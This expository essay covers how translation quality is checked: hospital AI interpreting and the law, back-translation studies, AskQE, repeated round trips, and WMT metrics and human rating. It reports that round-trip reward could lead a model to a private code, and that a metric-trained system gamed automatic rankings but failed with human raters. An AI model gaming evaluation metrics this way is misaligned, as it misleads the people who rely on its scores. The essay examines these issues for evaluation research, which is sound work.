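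The Seattle machine translations averaged 2.98 out of 5 for fluency, against 3.90 for the professional translations, and the Somali machine translations averaged only 2.08. This poor fluency offered some protection because many families would have realised that they were reading a bad translation, but more fluent systems remove that protection.

Doctors are not much better placed to notice interpreting errors. Feinberg and colleagues cite earlier research on voice translation in which health professionals said they had achieved their goals in over 80 per cent of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54 per cent. Neither figure measures accuracy. Feinberg and colleagues recommend teach-back, in which patients explain the instructions in their own words. This can reveal that a medicine was left out if the doctor asks about medicines, but the patient's answer passes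 through the same intermediary.

### What the law requires, and what a hospital should check

In the United States, Section 1557 of the 2010 Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. The regulation, published in the eCFR as *Meaningful access for individuals with limited English proficiency*, requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Most discharge instructions would meet at least one of these conditions.

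The requirement was still in the federal code on 20 July 2026. KFF's *HHS’s Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026) describes a later rule under which the health department stopped treating unequal effects alone as discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. The review requirement probably survives because Title VI is a separate law, but officials may be less inclined to pursue hospitals whose translations fail one language group without intent to discriminate.

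The rules are less clear for speech. Slator's *US HHS Clarifies Language Access Requirements* notes that the department described machine translation as "text based". The regulation requires hospitals to offer a qualified interpreter for conversations, and a legal commentary on Mondaq concludes that it neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes AI. The safeguard for documents would be hard to apply to speech because nobody can review a spoken rendition before the patient hears it.

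Even for documents, the regulation sets no limit on errors and does not say how to look for them. Review also takes time. According to Martos and colleagues, hospitals can sometimes get a professional translation within two hours but more often wait several days, by which time the family has gone home. Wu and colleagues cite a finding that only 8 per cent of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. For the rest, the realistic alternative to a flawed machine translation may be instructions in English. Tests of AI translation should therefore include what happens without translation, as Flores and colleagues did when they recorded visits with no interpreter.

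St James's Hospital in Dublin faces a similar choice. Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times*, reported in July that the hospital wanted a translation tool for urgent situations and short appointments. The hospital's essential requirements included "quality of translation in a medical context". In December, Emerson (2026), in *Lost in translation*, presented AI translation as a good news story, arguing that a tool that can work in an emergency department can succeed in most places. But no evaluation with error rates from St James's appears to be public, so it is unclear what "work" means here. Studies in other hospitals are a poor substitute because none of the AI studies above tested Ukrainian, the language St James's needed most often in 2025.

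The hospital could find out by recording a random sample of conversations, with the patients' consent, and having bilingual clinicians check them. If the clinicians found no dangerous error in 300 conversations, the hospital could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of all its interpreted conversations contained one. At the 2025 volume of interpreting, 1 per cent would be about 94 conversations a year.

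## Back-translation, from questionnaires to automated checks

Checking a sample of hospital conversations requires clinicians who know both languages, and many principals have no bilingual person to ask. Back-translation lets them check a rendition in their own language. One translator translates the source into the other language. Another, who has not seen the source, translates the rendition back, and the principal compares the result with the source. If the landlord's "by Friday" comes back from German as "by Monday", the landlord can see that something is wrong without knowing any German.

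Much of the evidence about back-translation comes from questionnaires. Researchers who survey several countries have to ask the same question in each, because otherwise a difference in answers may only reflect a difference in wording. The Cross-Cultural Survey Guidelines from the University of Michigan warn that a bad translation can ruin an otherwise sound survey. Klotz, Swider and Kwon (2023), in *Back-translation practices in organizational research*, call back-translation the dominant procedure for translating scales (sets of questions that measure a trait) in organisational psychology. They also found that researchers commonly leave out the details of how they did it.

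### Brislin's experiment on Guam

The standard reference for the method is an experiment that Richard Brislin (1970) ran at the University of Guam. Coulthard (2013), in *Rethinking Back-Translation for the Cross-Cultural Adaptation of Health-Related Questionnaires*, a medical translator's doctoral thesis, retells it in detail. Ninety-four students translated or back-translated six short essays between English and ten other languages, most of them Pacific languages, such as Chamorro and Palauan, whose structure is very different from English. The essays were about art, child-rearing, and race and intelligence. Brislin had also written a harder set but dropped it because the students could not begin to translate it.

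Brislin tried out five criteria for deciding whether a source and its rendition are equivalent:

1. Raters who need only English compare the source with the back-translation and mark each difference in meaning, such as "food" turning into "hunger".
2. Bilingual raters compare the source with the rendition itself.
3. Some people read the rendition and others the back-translation, and all of them answer questions about the facts in the passage.
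4. People follow instructions in English or in translation, and the researcher counts their mistakes.
5. Bilingual people answer a questionnaire in English, in translation or in a mixture of the two, and the researcher compares their answers.

A principal who knows only one language can only compare the two English texts, so it matters how well that comparison predicts the other results. Two raters largely agreed on which essays had come back badly, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.93. They agreed less about what was wrong, as only 51 to 64 per cent of the errors on the longer list were also on the shorter one.

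The number of errors in the English comparison had a correlation of 0.58 with the number that bilingual raters found in the rendition, so each count explains about a third of the variation in the other. It had almost no correlation (−0.02) with how many questions readers of the rendition got wrong, which was the experiment's most direct test of whether they had understood the essays. Brislin suggested that the questions may have been too easy. Readers averaged fewer than two mistakes per essay, which left little variation to predict.

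The tests of people's responses went better. Thirty speakers of Chamorro, Palauan or Kusaien assembled a picture from blue and green paper, half following English instructions and half following instructions in their own language. Nobody made more than one of the eight possible mistakes, even though Palauan has a single word for blue and green.

For the questionnaire, Brislin used the Marlowe-Crowne scale, 33 true-or-false statements that measure how far people describe themselves in a flattering way. Eighty bilingual students, randomly split into four groups of 20, answered it. Those who read it in English marked an average of 14.45 statements as true, and those who read it in Chamorro marked 14.20. The two groups with mixed versions averaged 14.00 and 13.95. Brislin concluded that the versions were equivalent. But individual scores had a standard deviation of about five, so groups of 20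 could not rule out a true difference of around three statements between the English and Chamorro versions. The bilingual students may also have guessed the English phrase behind an awkward Chamorro one, which the intended audience could not do.

All the materials in these response tests had already passed the English comparison, so the experiment cannot show that a version that failed it would have produced different responses. The Chamorro questionnaire also went through three rounds of translation and back-translation, which took more than 200 hours of work. When an item had no good Chamorro equivalent, the team changed the English, which Brislin called decentering. A politician whose speech is already on television cannot change the original in this way.

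### Three sentences that make the return journey

*Assessment of Questionnaire Translations*, a presentation by Behr and Hanke (2019), includes an example of a translation error that back-translation exposed. An English survey item gave "campaigning" as an example of charity work. The German translator chose *Wahlkampf*, which was translated back as "election campaigning". Anyone comparing the two English versions could see that the meaning had changed, and that a German respondent who campaigned for an animal charity might answer no.

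Suppose the landlord's message reaches Ms Novak in German as *Du musst die Schlüssel bis Freitag zurückgeben*. German has a familiar word for "you", *du*, and a polite one, *Sie*. A landlord who uses *du* to a tenant he hardly knows is being rude or patronising. Back-translation turns both words into "you", so the landlord reads "You must return the keys by Friday" and approves it. A more careful back-translator could convey the difference only by adding a note, because English has no everyday pronoun that keeps it.

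A literal translation of an idiom can mislead the audience even when back-translation restores the original wording. A mayor says, "We have applied for the money for the new school, and I'm keeping my fingers crossed." A literal German translation keeps the crossed fingers, and a literal back-translation restores the English exactly. But Germans press their thumbs for luck, and they associate crossed fingers mainly with making a promise insincerely. Some listeners would be puzzled, and some might wonder whether the mayor had applied at all. A good translator would write that the mayor is pressing thumbs, but a literal back-translation of that would look like a mistake.

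So comparing a back-translation with the original can favour the worse rendition. cApStAn, a translation-quality firm, gives a similar example from school tests. In some languages the correct word for "hexagon" means "six-sided figure", so a faithful translation of "How many sides does a hexagon have?" gives away the answer, yet the back-translation looks fine. A translator who knows the client will judge the work by back-translation also has a reason to stay close to the source's wording, even where a freer translation would serve the audience better.

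Brislin gave three reasons why a perfect back-translation could hide a poor rendition. The two translators may share a habit, such as always treating Spanish *amigo* and English "friend" as equivalents, although the words do not mean quite the same. A skilled back-translator may work out what a clumsy rendition was supposed to mean and write good English. Or the rendition may keep so much English grammar that it is easy to turn back into English but useless to people who know only the other language. Along with back-translation, Brislin therefore recommended having a bilingual person read the rendition critically and trying it out with members of the intended audience. The trial of the Chamorro questionnaire had revealed problems that back-translation missed.

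### Behr's critique and the team alternative

In *Assessing the use of back translation* (2017), Dorothée Behr, a survey methodologist at the German institute GESIS, used records from the 2012 European Quality of Life Survey to test how often these problems occur in practice. When additional people repeated the official comparison of original and back-translation, they did not consistently find the same flaws. Direct checks of the translations by native speakers showed that back-translation had uncovered some real problems but had missed many others and raised quite a few false alarms.

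Back-translation hid one problem in the statement "I have felt downhearted and depressed". The German version used *depressiv*, which suggests the illness more than a low mood, but the back-translator wrote "depressed", matching the original. Back-translation also raised a false alarm over an item about "a club, society or an association", which came back as "an association, a collective or a federation". The German was acceptable, and the return translation had introduced the strange English.

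Many survey researchers prefer TRAPD (translation, review, adjudication, pretesting and documentation), a team method that began with the European Social Survey. Two translators each translate the questionnaire, or divide it between them, and then go through the results with a reviewer. Someone with authority settles any questions the team cannot. The researchers test the translation on a few respondents and keep a record of the problems and decisions. Behr and Hanke think the method's most important feature is that people assess the text in the language respondents will read.

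Behr and Braun later compared back-translation with team translation in an experiment whose survey data appear in Behr (2022), *Back translation vs. team translation approach*. They started from German translations of questions from an international social survey and identified 29 problems, such as mistranslations and poor wording. The team's final version had none of these problems, but 22 remained after back-translation and correction.

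The effect on answers was much smaller. In a web survey, the researchers gave different respondents different versions of 15 items. Answers to five items differed significantly, but the researchers could clearly trace only one difference to an error that back-translation had left in. Most of the remaining errors were therefore too slight to change the average answer, at least in an attitude survey translated between two closely related languages. Behr had argued for TRAPD before the experiment, so a replication by people who favour back-translation would be useful.

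Coulthard goes further than Behr and calls back-translation unnecessary if the translators are experts. Brislin's translators were students whose English varied, and Coulthard argues that the method detected their weak English more than it measured translation quality. In one demonstration, two experienced translators worked together on a health questionnaire. A back-translation of one draft revealed no new problems and missed many that they had already discussed. But in a second demonstration, which used a simpler procedure, one translator was not skilled enough and the result was unacceptable.

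That failure is why a principal might still want a check. TRAPD produces better translations, but a principal who knows only the source language has to trust the team. The documentation helps, since a note such as "we used *Sie* because the speaker is the tenant's landlord" explains a choice that no English version of the message could show. Neither method is fast enough for a hospital emergency or a live speech, where checks would have to be automated.

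### Round trips by machine

Many people test a translation program by having it translate its output back into the original language, which takes seconds. The linguist Harold Somers examined this practice in 2005 and concluded that it was good for "absolutely nothing," as quoted in *The Efficacy of Round-trip Translation for MT Evaluation* (2010).

Somers's main objection is that a round trip tests two translations at once, so a bad result may come from either one. If a program gets 90 per cent of phrases right in each direction and its mistakes are independent, about 81 per cent will survive the round trip. The principal sees 19 damaged phrases in every 100, but only ten of them were wrong in the version the audience received, and the other nine went wrong on the way back. Brislin had met the same problem with human translators. Bilingual raters judged one set of Palauan renditions to be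 among the best, but a poor back-translator ruined the result. Software engineers who use round trips to look for bugs have the problem too, and *SemMT* (2020) discusses a way to work out automatically which translation failed.

A good result can also mislead. Older statistical programs copied words they could not translate straight into the output, so those words were already in the original language for the return trip. A program that copied the whole text would get a perfect score without translating anything. Scores could also be too low, because early scoring methods compared surface wording and took marks off a text that came back as an accurate paraphrase, as *Revisiting Round-Trip Translation for Quality Estimation* (2020) explains.

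Later work has partly restored confidence in back-translation, because neural systems do not copy in this way and newer automatic metrics compare meaning. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) cite a 2023 paper by Zhuo and colleagues as confirmation that round trips are now an effective way to evaluate translation without a reference. They built a test from 200 texts, including abstracts, slang, and passages that depend on politeness or implied meaning, and sent each through eight sequences of languages. A large language model then judged the returned English against the original, using MQM categories.

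The test's scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two chatbot answers. The comparison covered only six model versions, so the two rankings were identical except that one pair of neighbours swapped places. LMArena voters also judge how good an answer is in their own language, and they were not checking translations against a source. The finding shows that round trips can sort better multilingual models from worse ones, but it does not show that a message was conveyed accurately to its audience just because it returned intact.

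One reason for doubt is that a single model usually translates in both directions and may undo its own mistakes, like two translators who share the *amigo* habit. *Rule-Based, Neural and LLM Back-Translation* (2024) tested programs for Ladin, a small language of the Italian Alps, and found that scores fell when a different program did the return translation. This is consistent with shared habits, though different programs may simply word things differently. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark that translates 100 English sentences into each of 29 languages and back, makes the return translation in a separate request so that the model cannot see the source. This prevents the model from copying the source, but the two translations can still share habits, and the paper acknowledges that its scores mix the quality of both.

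The danger grows if developers train a model to do well on round trips. A model rewarded only for the returned English could in principle learn a private code that no speaker of the middle language understands. *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises this possibility for its own training method. The researchers checked the middle-language renditions and found that their accuracy and fluency had improved. Ruling out the problem required this check, which a principal who speaks only one language cannot do.

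### Asking questions of both versions

Round-trip scores have a practical drawback for someone with a single message to send: a similarity of 0.8 is hard to act on. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, replace the score with questions. Their program is designed for an English speaker who has to decide whether a French translation of, say, a public health notice is good enough to publish. It works in four steps:

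1. One language model (GPT-4o) breaks the English source into single facts. A smaller program discards any that contradict the source.
2. Another model (Llama-3 70B) writes questions from the source and the remaining facts, on average between three and four per passage.
3. Google Translate turns the French back into English. Llama answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
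4. The program measures how similar the two answers to each question are and averages the results. If D is the similarity of a pair of answers and there are N questions, the score is the sum of all the D values divided by N.

This resembles Brislin's third criterion but is automated. Researchers have used comprehension questions to test machine translation since the 1990s, but people usually had to answer them. An earlier automatic version, MTEQA, took its questions from a reference translation, which the English speaker in this situation does not have.

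If the deadline in the landlord's message becomes Monday, a question such as "When must Ms Novak return the keys?" gets the answers "by Friday" and "by Monday", and the landlord spots the problem at once. The average score is less helpful. Those two answers share one word of two, so they score 0.5 on the word-overlap measure. If the answers to two other questions match, the average is (1 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or about 0.83, although Ms Novak would miss the deadline. Ki and colleagues point out that the program could instead list the questions with different answers, and this seems the better choice for a short message.

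They first tested the program on COVID-19 texts in Spanish, French, Hindi, Tagalog and Chinese, using good translations to which GPT-4o had added eight kinds of errors. The average word-overlap score was 0.815 for translations with spelling mistakes and 0.496 for those with changes to the meaning of a word or phrase. Scores differed less for real errors. In biomedical translations that professionals had marked for errors, passages without significant errors averaged 0.736 and those with critical errors averaged 0.688.

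Ki and colleagues then simulated the decision to accept or reject each biomedical translation. Accepting was correct if the professionals had found nothing worse than a minor error. AskQE led to the correct decision 75.75 per cent of the time, compared with 68.85 per cent for a direct comparison of the source with its back-translation, and 63.77 and 59.57 per cent for two leading automatic metrics.

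That lead is less impressive than it looks. A cruder version of AskQE, which rejected a translation only if at least five answers didn't match, scored 74.19 per cent. Since the program wrote an average of 3.4 questions per passage, this version can have rejected very few translations. Accepting every translation would probably have scored nearly as well. The measure also treats releasing a dangerous translation as no worse than rejecting a harmless one. A trial with real users that counted missed critical errors separately would better show the program's value.

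AskQE is weakest on tone. It had difficulty detecting changes of intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", which Ki and colleagues classed as minor errors. Almost half of its questions asked for a quantity or a definition, and fewer than 1 per cent asked for a judgement. If "you must return the keys by Friday" becomes "you can return the keys by Friday", the question "When should Ms Novak return the keys?" has the same answer in both versions.

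Better questions could fix part of this. The program could always check whether the speaker is ordering, permitting or requesting something, and how certain the speaker sounds. But it could not check the choice between *du* and *Sie*, because both come back into English as "you". Ki and colleagues expect a good back-translation to add errors, if anything, and rarely to conceal them. That is reasonable for numbers and names, but it fails for errors like the German *depressiv* and the mayor's crossed fingers.

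### A hundred round trips

Messages often pass through more than one translation. A news agency translates a speech, a website in a third country translates the agency's report, and somebody translates the website's version back. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) studied how errors build up when language models translate a text repeatedly. They had models translate 450 English passages of 100 to 200 words, taken from news articles, book summaries and film scripts, into another language and back 100 times. Each round trip started from the output of the last. The languages were French, German, Dutch, Vietnamese, Chinese and Thai. A judge model measured accuracy by splitting each returned text into single facts and checking them against the original.

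One news item concerned a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. The driver was fined. After two trips through Thai, the car was damaged rather than written off, and worth "up to" £50,000. By the tenth trip, a bus had received a fine of $50,000. By the fiftieth, the bus had received $50,000 in compensation after a rock hit it, and there had been an explosion. By the hundredth, the compensation had gone to a small car.

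An early change softened "wrote off" to "damage", which raters would class as minor, and later versions built on such changes. Someone who compared each version only with the one before might have approved most of the steps that turned a fine into compensation. A check on a chain of translations therefore has to compare later versions with the original.

Accuracy fell slowly through French, German and Dutch and fastest through Thai. On the news articles, one model, Llama, lost accuracy between four and five times as fast through Thai as through French, on average. Mohamed and colleagues suggest that the models had seen less Thai in training. Accuracy fell much further when languages and models were mixed. When each trip ran through French, Thai, Chinese and German in random order, with one of two models chosen at random for each translation, the original supported only about 5 per cent of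 the facts in the resulting text by the tenth trip.

The settings made a large difference. Temperature controls how much randomness a language model uses when choosing words. With the temperature close to zero, accuracy through French dropped slightly in the first two trips and then stayed level. Stricter instructions to preserve the meaning also helped. However, once a text has settled into wording that the model reproduces in both directions, another round trip will not reveal the errors that remain from the first two.

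The experiment used small models, with seven to nine billion parameters, and much stronger ones are now in use. The nearest thing to a follow-up is the 2026 test by Skorobogat and colleagues, which used leading open models to send texts through sequences of languages, though only once. These models scored above 88 out of 100 on sequences of widely used languages but below 50 on sequences of languages with little training data. Skorobogat and colleagues treat any score under 80 as needing human review. They also found that models instructed to translate faithfully kept awkward phrases awkward when translating back, which makes Brislin's worry about the over-helpful back-translator less serious for machines. For languages with little training data, a low score could still come from any translation step, and a principal is least likely to know a bilingual person who could find out which.

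## Expert error marking and automatic metrics at the Conference on Machine Translation

Most people who speak through an AI intermediary have no bilingual reader to compare the translation with the original, but the Conference on Machine Translation recruits hundreds. The conference, known as WMT because it began as a workshop, has held a public contest every year since 2006. The organisers release new texts, research teams and companies submit translations, and human raters judge them. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 contest, which compared 60 systems. Participants submitted 36, and the organisers added the other 24 by running well-known language models and online services on the same texts.

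The contest is meant to compare translation systems, so its main scores are averages over many texts and speakers. Those averages reflect tone only if the raters, and the programs that imitate them, take it into account when scoring.

### How MQM turns errors into a score

In MQM, a professional translator compares the translation with the source, marks every incorrect stretch of text, and gives each error a category and a severity. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag et al., 2021) sets out the version that WMT uses. Its main categories are accuracy (omissions, additions, mistranslations), fluency (grammar, spelling, wrong register), terminology, style, and local conventions such as date formats.

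A minor error costs 1 point and a major error costs 5. A minor punctuation slip costs only 0.1, and a passage so garbled that the rater can't pick out separate errors costs 25. For N passages, the score is:

Score = −(minor errors + 5 × major errors + 0.1 × punctuation slips + 25 × garbled passages) / N

A perfect score is zero. At WMT25, the human translations from English into Korean averaged −1.9 per passage, about the penalty for two minor errors.

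Suppose a trade union writes to a factory owner, who reads the letter in translation. The table shows the letter's five sentences and what the translation means, both in English.

| The union wrote | The owner reads |
|---|---|
| We demand a meeting this week. | We request a meeting this week. |
| You broke our agreement. | You departed from our agreement. |
| Your offer is insulting. | Your offer is disappointing. |
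| Our members are furious. | Our members are unhappy. |
| We expect an answer by Friday. | We hope for an answer by Friday. |

A strict rater might call the last change major, but marking all five as minor would be reasonable because the owner still learns what the union wants and why. The total is then 5 points, or a score of −1 over five passages. A second rendition keeps the tone throughout but asks for an answer by Monday, which is one major error and also loses 5 points. A third loses 5 points for misspelling a name, repeating a word, using one clumsy phrase, softening one sentence and hardening another.

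An owner who reads the second rendition will answer late, and one who reads the third will notice some bad writing. An owner who reads the first may decide that the union isn't serious, because the five softenings together give that impression. MQM adds up the softenings as if they were unrelated.

The error categories don't show the pattern either. A rater might file "request" under mistranslation, "departed from" under awkward style and "unhappy" under register, which would spread the softenings over three rows of a results table. A signed average like the one for Systems A and B does show the pattern. It is the points lost to softening minus the points lost to hardening, divided by all the points lost, and it equals 1 for the first rendition and 0 for the other two.

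### Why WMT turned to experts

WMT used to rely heavily on crowd workers, people recruited online who gave each translation an overall rating. Freitag and colleagues asked professional translators to mark errors in translations from the 2020 contest, from English into German and from Chinese into English. For each language pair, they used ten of the best entries, including human translations. The professionals' rankings differed substantially from the crowd's. The professionals clearly preferred the human translations, while the crowd had ranked some machine translations higher. Some automatic metrics agreed with the professionals better than the crowd workers did.

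Marking every error by category is slow, so WMT now mostly uses a faster method called Error Span Annotation (ESA). Raters mark each faulty stretch of words as a minor or major error, without categorizing it, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. Marking the errors first makes raters less likely to overlook them when they choose the score. WMT25 used ESA for 14 of its 16 human-rated language pairs and MQM for the other two.

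*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) ties scores to descriptions. A score of 85 or more means that the translation conveys the meaning completely and sounds natural, 45 to 60 means that the main ideas come across with noticeable inaccuracies, and 20 or less means that the translation violates the meaning. One advantage of the overall score over an MQM total is that a rater who feels that the union's letter has lost its anger can take off more points than five small errors would justify. But the score doesn't record why the rater took them off.

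### What expert raters miss

Expert raters often disagree. Zouhar and colleagues had professional translators rate English texts translated into Japanese, and two raters' scores for the same translation differed by 20 points on average. When raters saw three translations of a text side by side, the difference fell to 17 points and the average time per passage fell from 78 to 54 seconds. The side-by-side display could also help raters notice changes in tone, because a rater who sees "demand" in one version is more likely to question "request" in the next. It wouldn't help if all three translations softened the original sentence.

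Averaging removes much of the random disagreement. WMT25 collected about 400 ratings per system for each language pair. If the errors in those ratings are independent, their average has about a twentieth of the error of a single rating. A principal with a single message doesn't get that benefit. Averaging also doesn't correct for anything the raters all tend to overlook.

WMT's raters may overlook many errors. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's ESA markings with those of highly skilled professional translators who used a more detailed procedure. The translators found 90 per cent of the errors that WMT's raters had marked, but the raters had marked only 21 per cent of the errors that the translators found.

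Some of the extra errors may be matters of taste, and the detailed procedure has a severity level for errors that are "negligible or arguable". *Beyond Prompts* (2026), which converts these markings into MQM scores, leaves that level out because MQM has no equivalent. Omitting it is sensible for ranking systems, but the scores would then not show whether a system consistently chose the slightly weaker of two acceptable words, much as the hospital raters' threshold for harm would hide softened warnings.

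Raters who mark errors also give no credit for what a translation does well. At WMT25, literary texts received the highest scores, although literature is supposed to be hard to translate. Kocmi and colleagues point out that the organisers had not selected these texts for difficulty, and that raters looking for errors may give high marks to a translation that has no mistakes but loses the author's voice.

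In an attempt to fix this for Serbian, a researcher with translation experience re-rated 40 documents and also marked "rewards", passages that depart from the source's wording but keep its meaning and sound completely natural. A mid-ranked system called GemTrans had the most, at 5.7 per cent of its words, against 4.2 per cent for the human translator. The researcher also found that the official raters had left some non-existent words unmarked and had marked some correct passages as wrong. One person's judgement of 40 documents is limited evidence, but it suggests that systems can rank differently when they are judged by their successes rather than their errors.

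### Counting shared words

Human ratings take weeks to collect, so developers use automatic metrics in between. The oldest in common use is BLEU, which measures how many of a rendition's words and phrases also appear in a reference translation. It works in three steps:

1. The program finds the share of single words in the rendition that also occur in the reference, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words.
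2. It multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root.
3. If the rendition is shorter than the reference, it lowers the score, because otherwise a system could do well by translating only the easy words.

Suppose the reference translation of the landlord's message is "You must return the keys by Friday." The rendition "You can return the keys by Friday" shares six of its seven words with the reference, four of its six pairs of consecutive words, three of its five triples and two of its four sequences of four. The score is (6/7 × 4/6 × 3/5 × 2/4)^(1/4), or about 0.64.

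| Rendition | BLEU | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
| You must return the keys by Monday | 0.81 | No, wrong day |
| You can return the keys by Friday | 0.64 | No, permission instead of an order |
| You have to return the keys by Friday | 0.54 | Yes |

The only faithful translation ranks last. BLEU's inventors meant it for whole test sets, where chance misrankings like this one partly cancel out, and extra reference translations would also help. The related metric chrF compares sequences of characters instead of words, so it gives "returned" some credit for resembling "return". Neither metric distinguishes important words from unimportant ones.

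### Learning from human ratings

COMET predicts the rating a person would give a translation, instead of measuring its overlap with a reference. A multilingual language model turns the source, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, which tend to be similar for texts with similar meanings. A smaller network combines the three lists into a score. Training adjusts COMET to reduce the squared difference between its scores and human ratings of the same translations. After many thousands of examples, it can learn to score "have to" as highly as "must".

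A metric trained on expert ratings also learns the raters' habits. If raters seldom take points off for a softened demand, a metric that predicts their ratings accurately will seldom do so either.

A message that nobody has translated before has no reference translation, so some metrics work without one. CometKiwi, a relative of COMET, is trained to predict ratings from only the source and the rendition. Kocmi and colleagues tested it on human translations, both intact and damaged in various ways. The intact translations averaged 0.55, and untranslated copies of the source averaged 0.23. Translations that stopped after the first half of the message averaged 0.38, less than a third lower than the intact ones.

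A metric without a reference can also give high scores to text in the wrong language. Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026), in *In the Blind*, had seven models translate 3,277 documents for WMT26 and used metrics to select the best version of each. Of the 198 winning translations into Belarusian, 63 were in Ukrainian or Russian. The metrics had scored fluent text in a neighbouring language higher than correct Belarusian. Adding an automatic language check solved the problem, but such checks only catch faults that someone has thought of.

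Politeness is a subtler problem. An English source doesn't indicate whether "you" should become *du* or *Sie* in German, so a metric that compares only the two texts has little basis for penalizing either. Machine Translate's *WMT26*, a copy of the conference programme, lists a paper by Thavarasa, Thevakumar and Sukumar with a similar complaint about reference-free evaluation in its subtitle: "Dropping a Distinction the Source Never Made Is Free". A metric would need information about who is speaking to whom, which people usually have but test sets often leave out.

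### Asking a language model to mark errors

An LLM judge can imitate an MQM rater. The developer gives a language model the source, the rendition and a list of error types, and asks it to mark each error, name its type, rate its severity and then give a score. The model needs no training on human ratings, and it can explain the errors it marked.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), from the Chinese company Tencent, describes a judge of this kind called TransRubric. Tencent compared it with ten human annotators on 651 translations between Chinese and English. The annotators' scores for the same translation had an average standard deviation of 15.6 points, compared with 3.3 points across ten runs of TransRubric. In choosing the better of two translations, TransRubric agreed with translation experts 59.9 per cent of the time, while the annotators averaged 54.7 per cent.

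Both figures are not far above the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so these were hard choices between similar translations. The consistency is useful for comparing systems, but it can make a judge seem more reliable than it is. A judge that misses softened demands will probably miss them on all ten runs, so running it again won't expose the problem. Ten people with different habits might disagree, which could reveal it.

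LLM judges have the advantage that a developer could simply add a line to the prompt asking whether each error makes the speaker sound firmer or milder. Someone would first have to test the answers against human judgements, since a model that tends to choose mild wording when it translates might fail to flag such wording when it judges.

Cost is now less of an obstacle to automatic evaluation. *Pterodactyl* (Garland and Berger, 2026) describes LLM judges as complex and costly to run, and presents a version that uses faster, cheaper models. The official WMT26 findings on automatic evaluation are subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". Hospitals and lawyers could run a compact open model on their own computers, without sending confidential words to another company.

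### WMT25 and the end of easy tests

Kocmi and colleagues subtitled their report "Time to Stop Evaluating on Easy Test Sets". A text so simple that every system translates it well doesn't help people choose between them. For WMT25, the organisers used a program that predicts from the source alone how hard a text will be to translate, and kept the hardest news articles, social media threads and speech recordings. They then chose the half of the full test set that the systems had translated most differently, and human raters judged only that half.

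Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, finishing in the top group for 14 of the 16 language pairs. The human translations finished in the top group for only six of the 15 pairs that had them. These results don't show that machines had overtaken translators in general, because the human translations came from several commercial agencies, without the repeated checking that a sworn translation or a published novel receives, and raters may have preferred the machines' style. In Icelandic, the human translation scored 87.5 and Gemini's 77.6.

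Speech was the hardest category. It consisted of 30- to 50-second YouTube clips with automatic transcripts that contained mistakes. Systems could use the original recordings, but one that relied on the transcript could mistranslate a speaker because the transcript was wrong.

Before the human raters began, the organisers ranked all the systems with a combination of five metrics: two LLM judges, CometKiwi, xCOMET (a version of COMET that also marks errors) and Google's MetricX. Their rankings often differed. For about 24 per cent of the translated paragraphs, two metrics placed the same system at positions at least 60 per cent of the full ranking apart.

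The combined metric ranking put Tencent's Shy-hunyuan-MT first in every human-rated language pair except English to Bhojpuri. Human raters put it first or joint first in only a few. The largest gap was in Egyptian Arabic, where the best possible metric rank is 1 and the best possible human score is 100.

| System | Metric ranking | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 1.0 | 3.2 |
| Algharb | 2.7 | 3.2 |
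| GPT-4.1 | 6.7 | 77.0 |
| CommandA | 8.6 | 74.0 |
| Human translator | not ranked | 78.5 |

Kocmi and colleagues note that systems tended to write Modern Standard Arabic, the formal variety used in news and official documents, instead of everyday Egyptian Arabic. This probably explains the scores near zero. A speaker who wanted to sound conversational would have sounded formal in every sentence, and a metric that lacks information about the requested variety has no basis for penalizing this. Only three raters provided the human scores, but they agreed almost perfectly.

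### Why a system can score too well

Egyptian Arabic was an extreme case, but Shy-hunyuan-MT also fell in Japanese, from first in the metric ranking to joint eighth in the human one. Its developers had trained it with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces translations and learns to make high-scoring ones more likely. The scores came from a version of xCOMET and from an LLM judge, and the organisers' metric ranking used metrics closely related to both. Kocmi and colleagues think this overlap may explain the gap between the two rankings.

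A system can get a similar advantage without any training by producing many candidate translations, scoring them with a metric and submitting the highest-scoring one. Nine teams at WMT25 reported using reference-free metrics, and 11 used a related method that picks the candidate most similar to the others.

Choosing the candidate with the highest metric score inflates that score because no metric is perfect. A metric's score is M = Q + E, where Q is the translation's true quality and E is the metric's error. The candidate with the highest M is likely to have a high Q, which the developer wants, but also a high E. If Q and E are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, then on average only half of the gain in M is a real gain in quality, but measuring the result with the same metric counts all of it.

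Using a metric to choose between translations can also bias them consistently in one direction. Suppose a system produces a firm and a mild version of each sentence in the union's letter, both equally accurate, and the metric scores the mild version 0.1 points higher. That difference is negligible for any one sentence, but a system that always picks the higher score will choose the mild version every time, and the whole letter will sound mild. No WMT result shows that this has happened, but WMT's scores couldn't show it if it had.

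Human evaluation largely solves the problem of inflated scores, because a system can't search thousands of candidate translations for ones that this year's raters would overrate. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warned that its metric scores might favour systems that use metrics to choose their output, and that the human ranking would replace them. Metrics still had some influence, because the metric ranking determined which systems the human raters saw, about 18 or 19 for each language pair. CommandA, which the raters placed third in Egyptian Arabic, could have been excluded from human evaluation if more systems had been optimised for the metrics.

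For the next contest, WMT (2026) therefore planned to have people rate every system except obviously broken ones, and not to publish a preliminary ranking based on automatic metrics.

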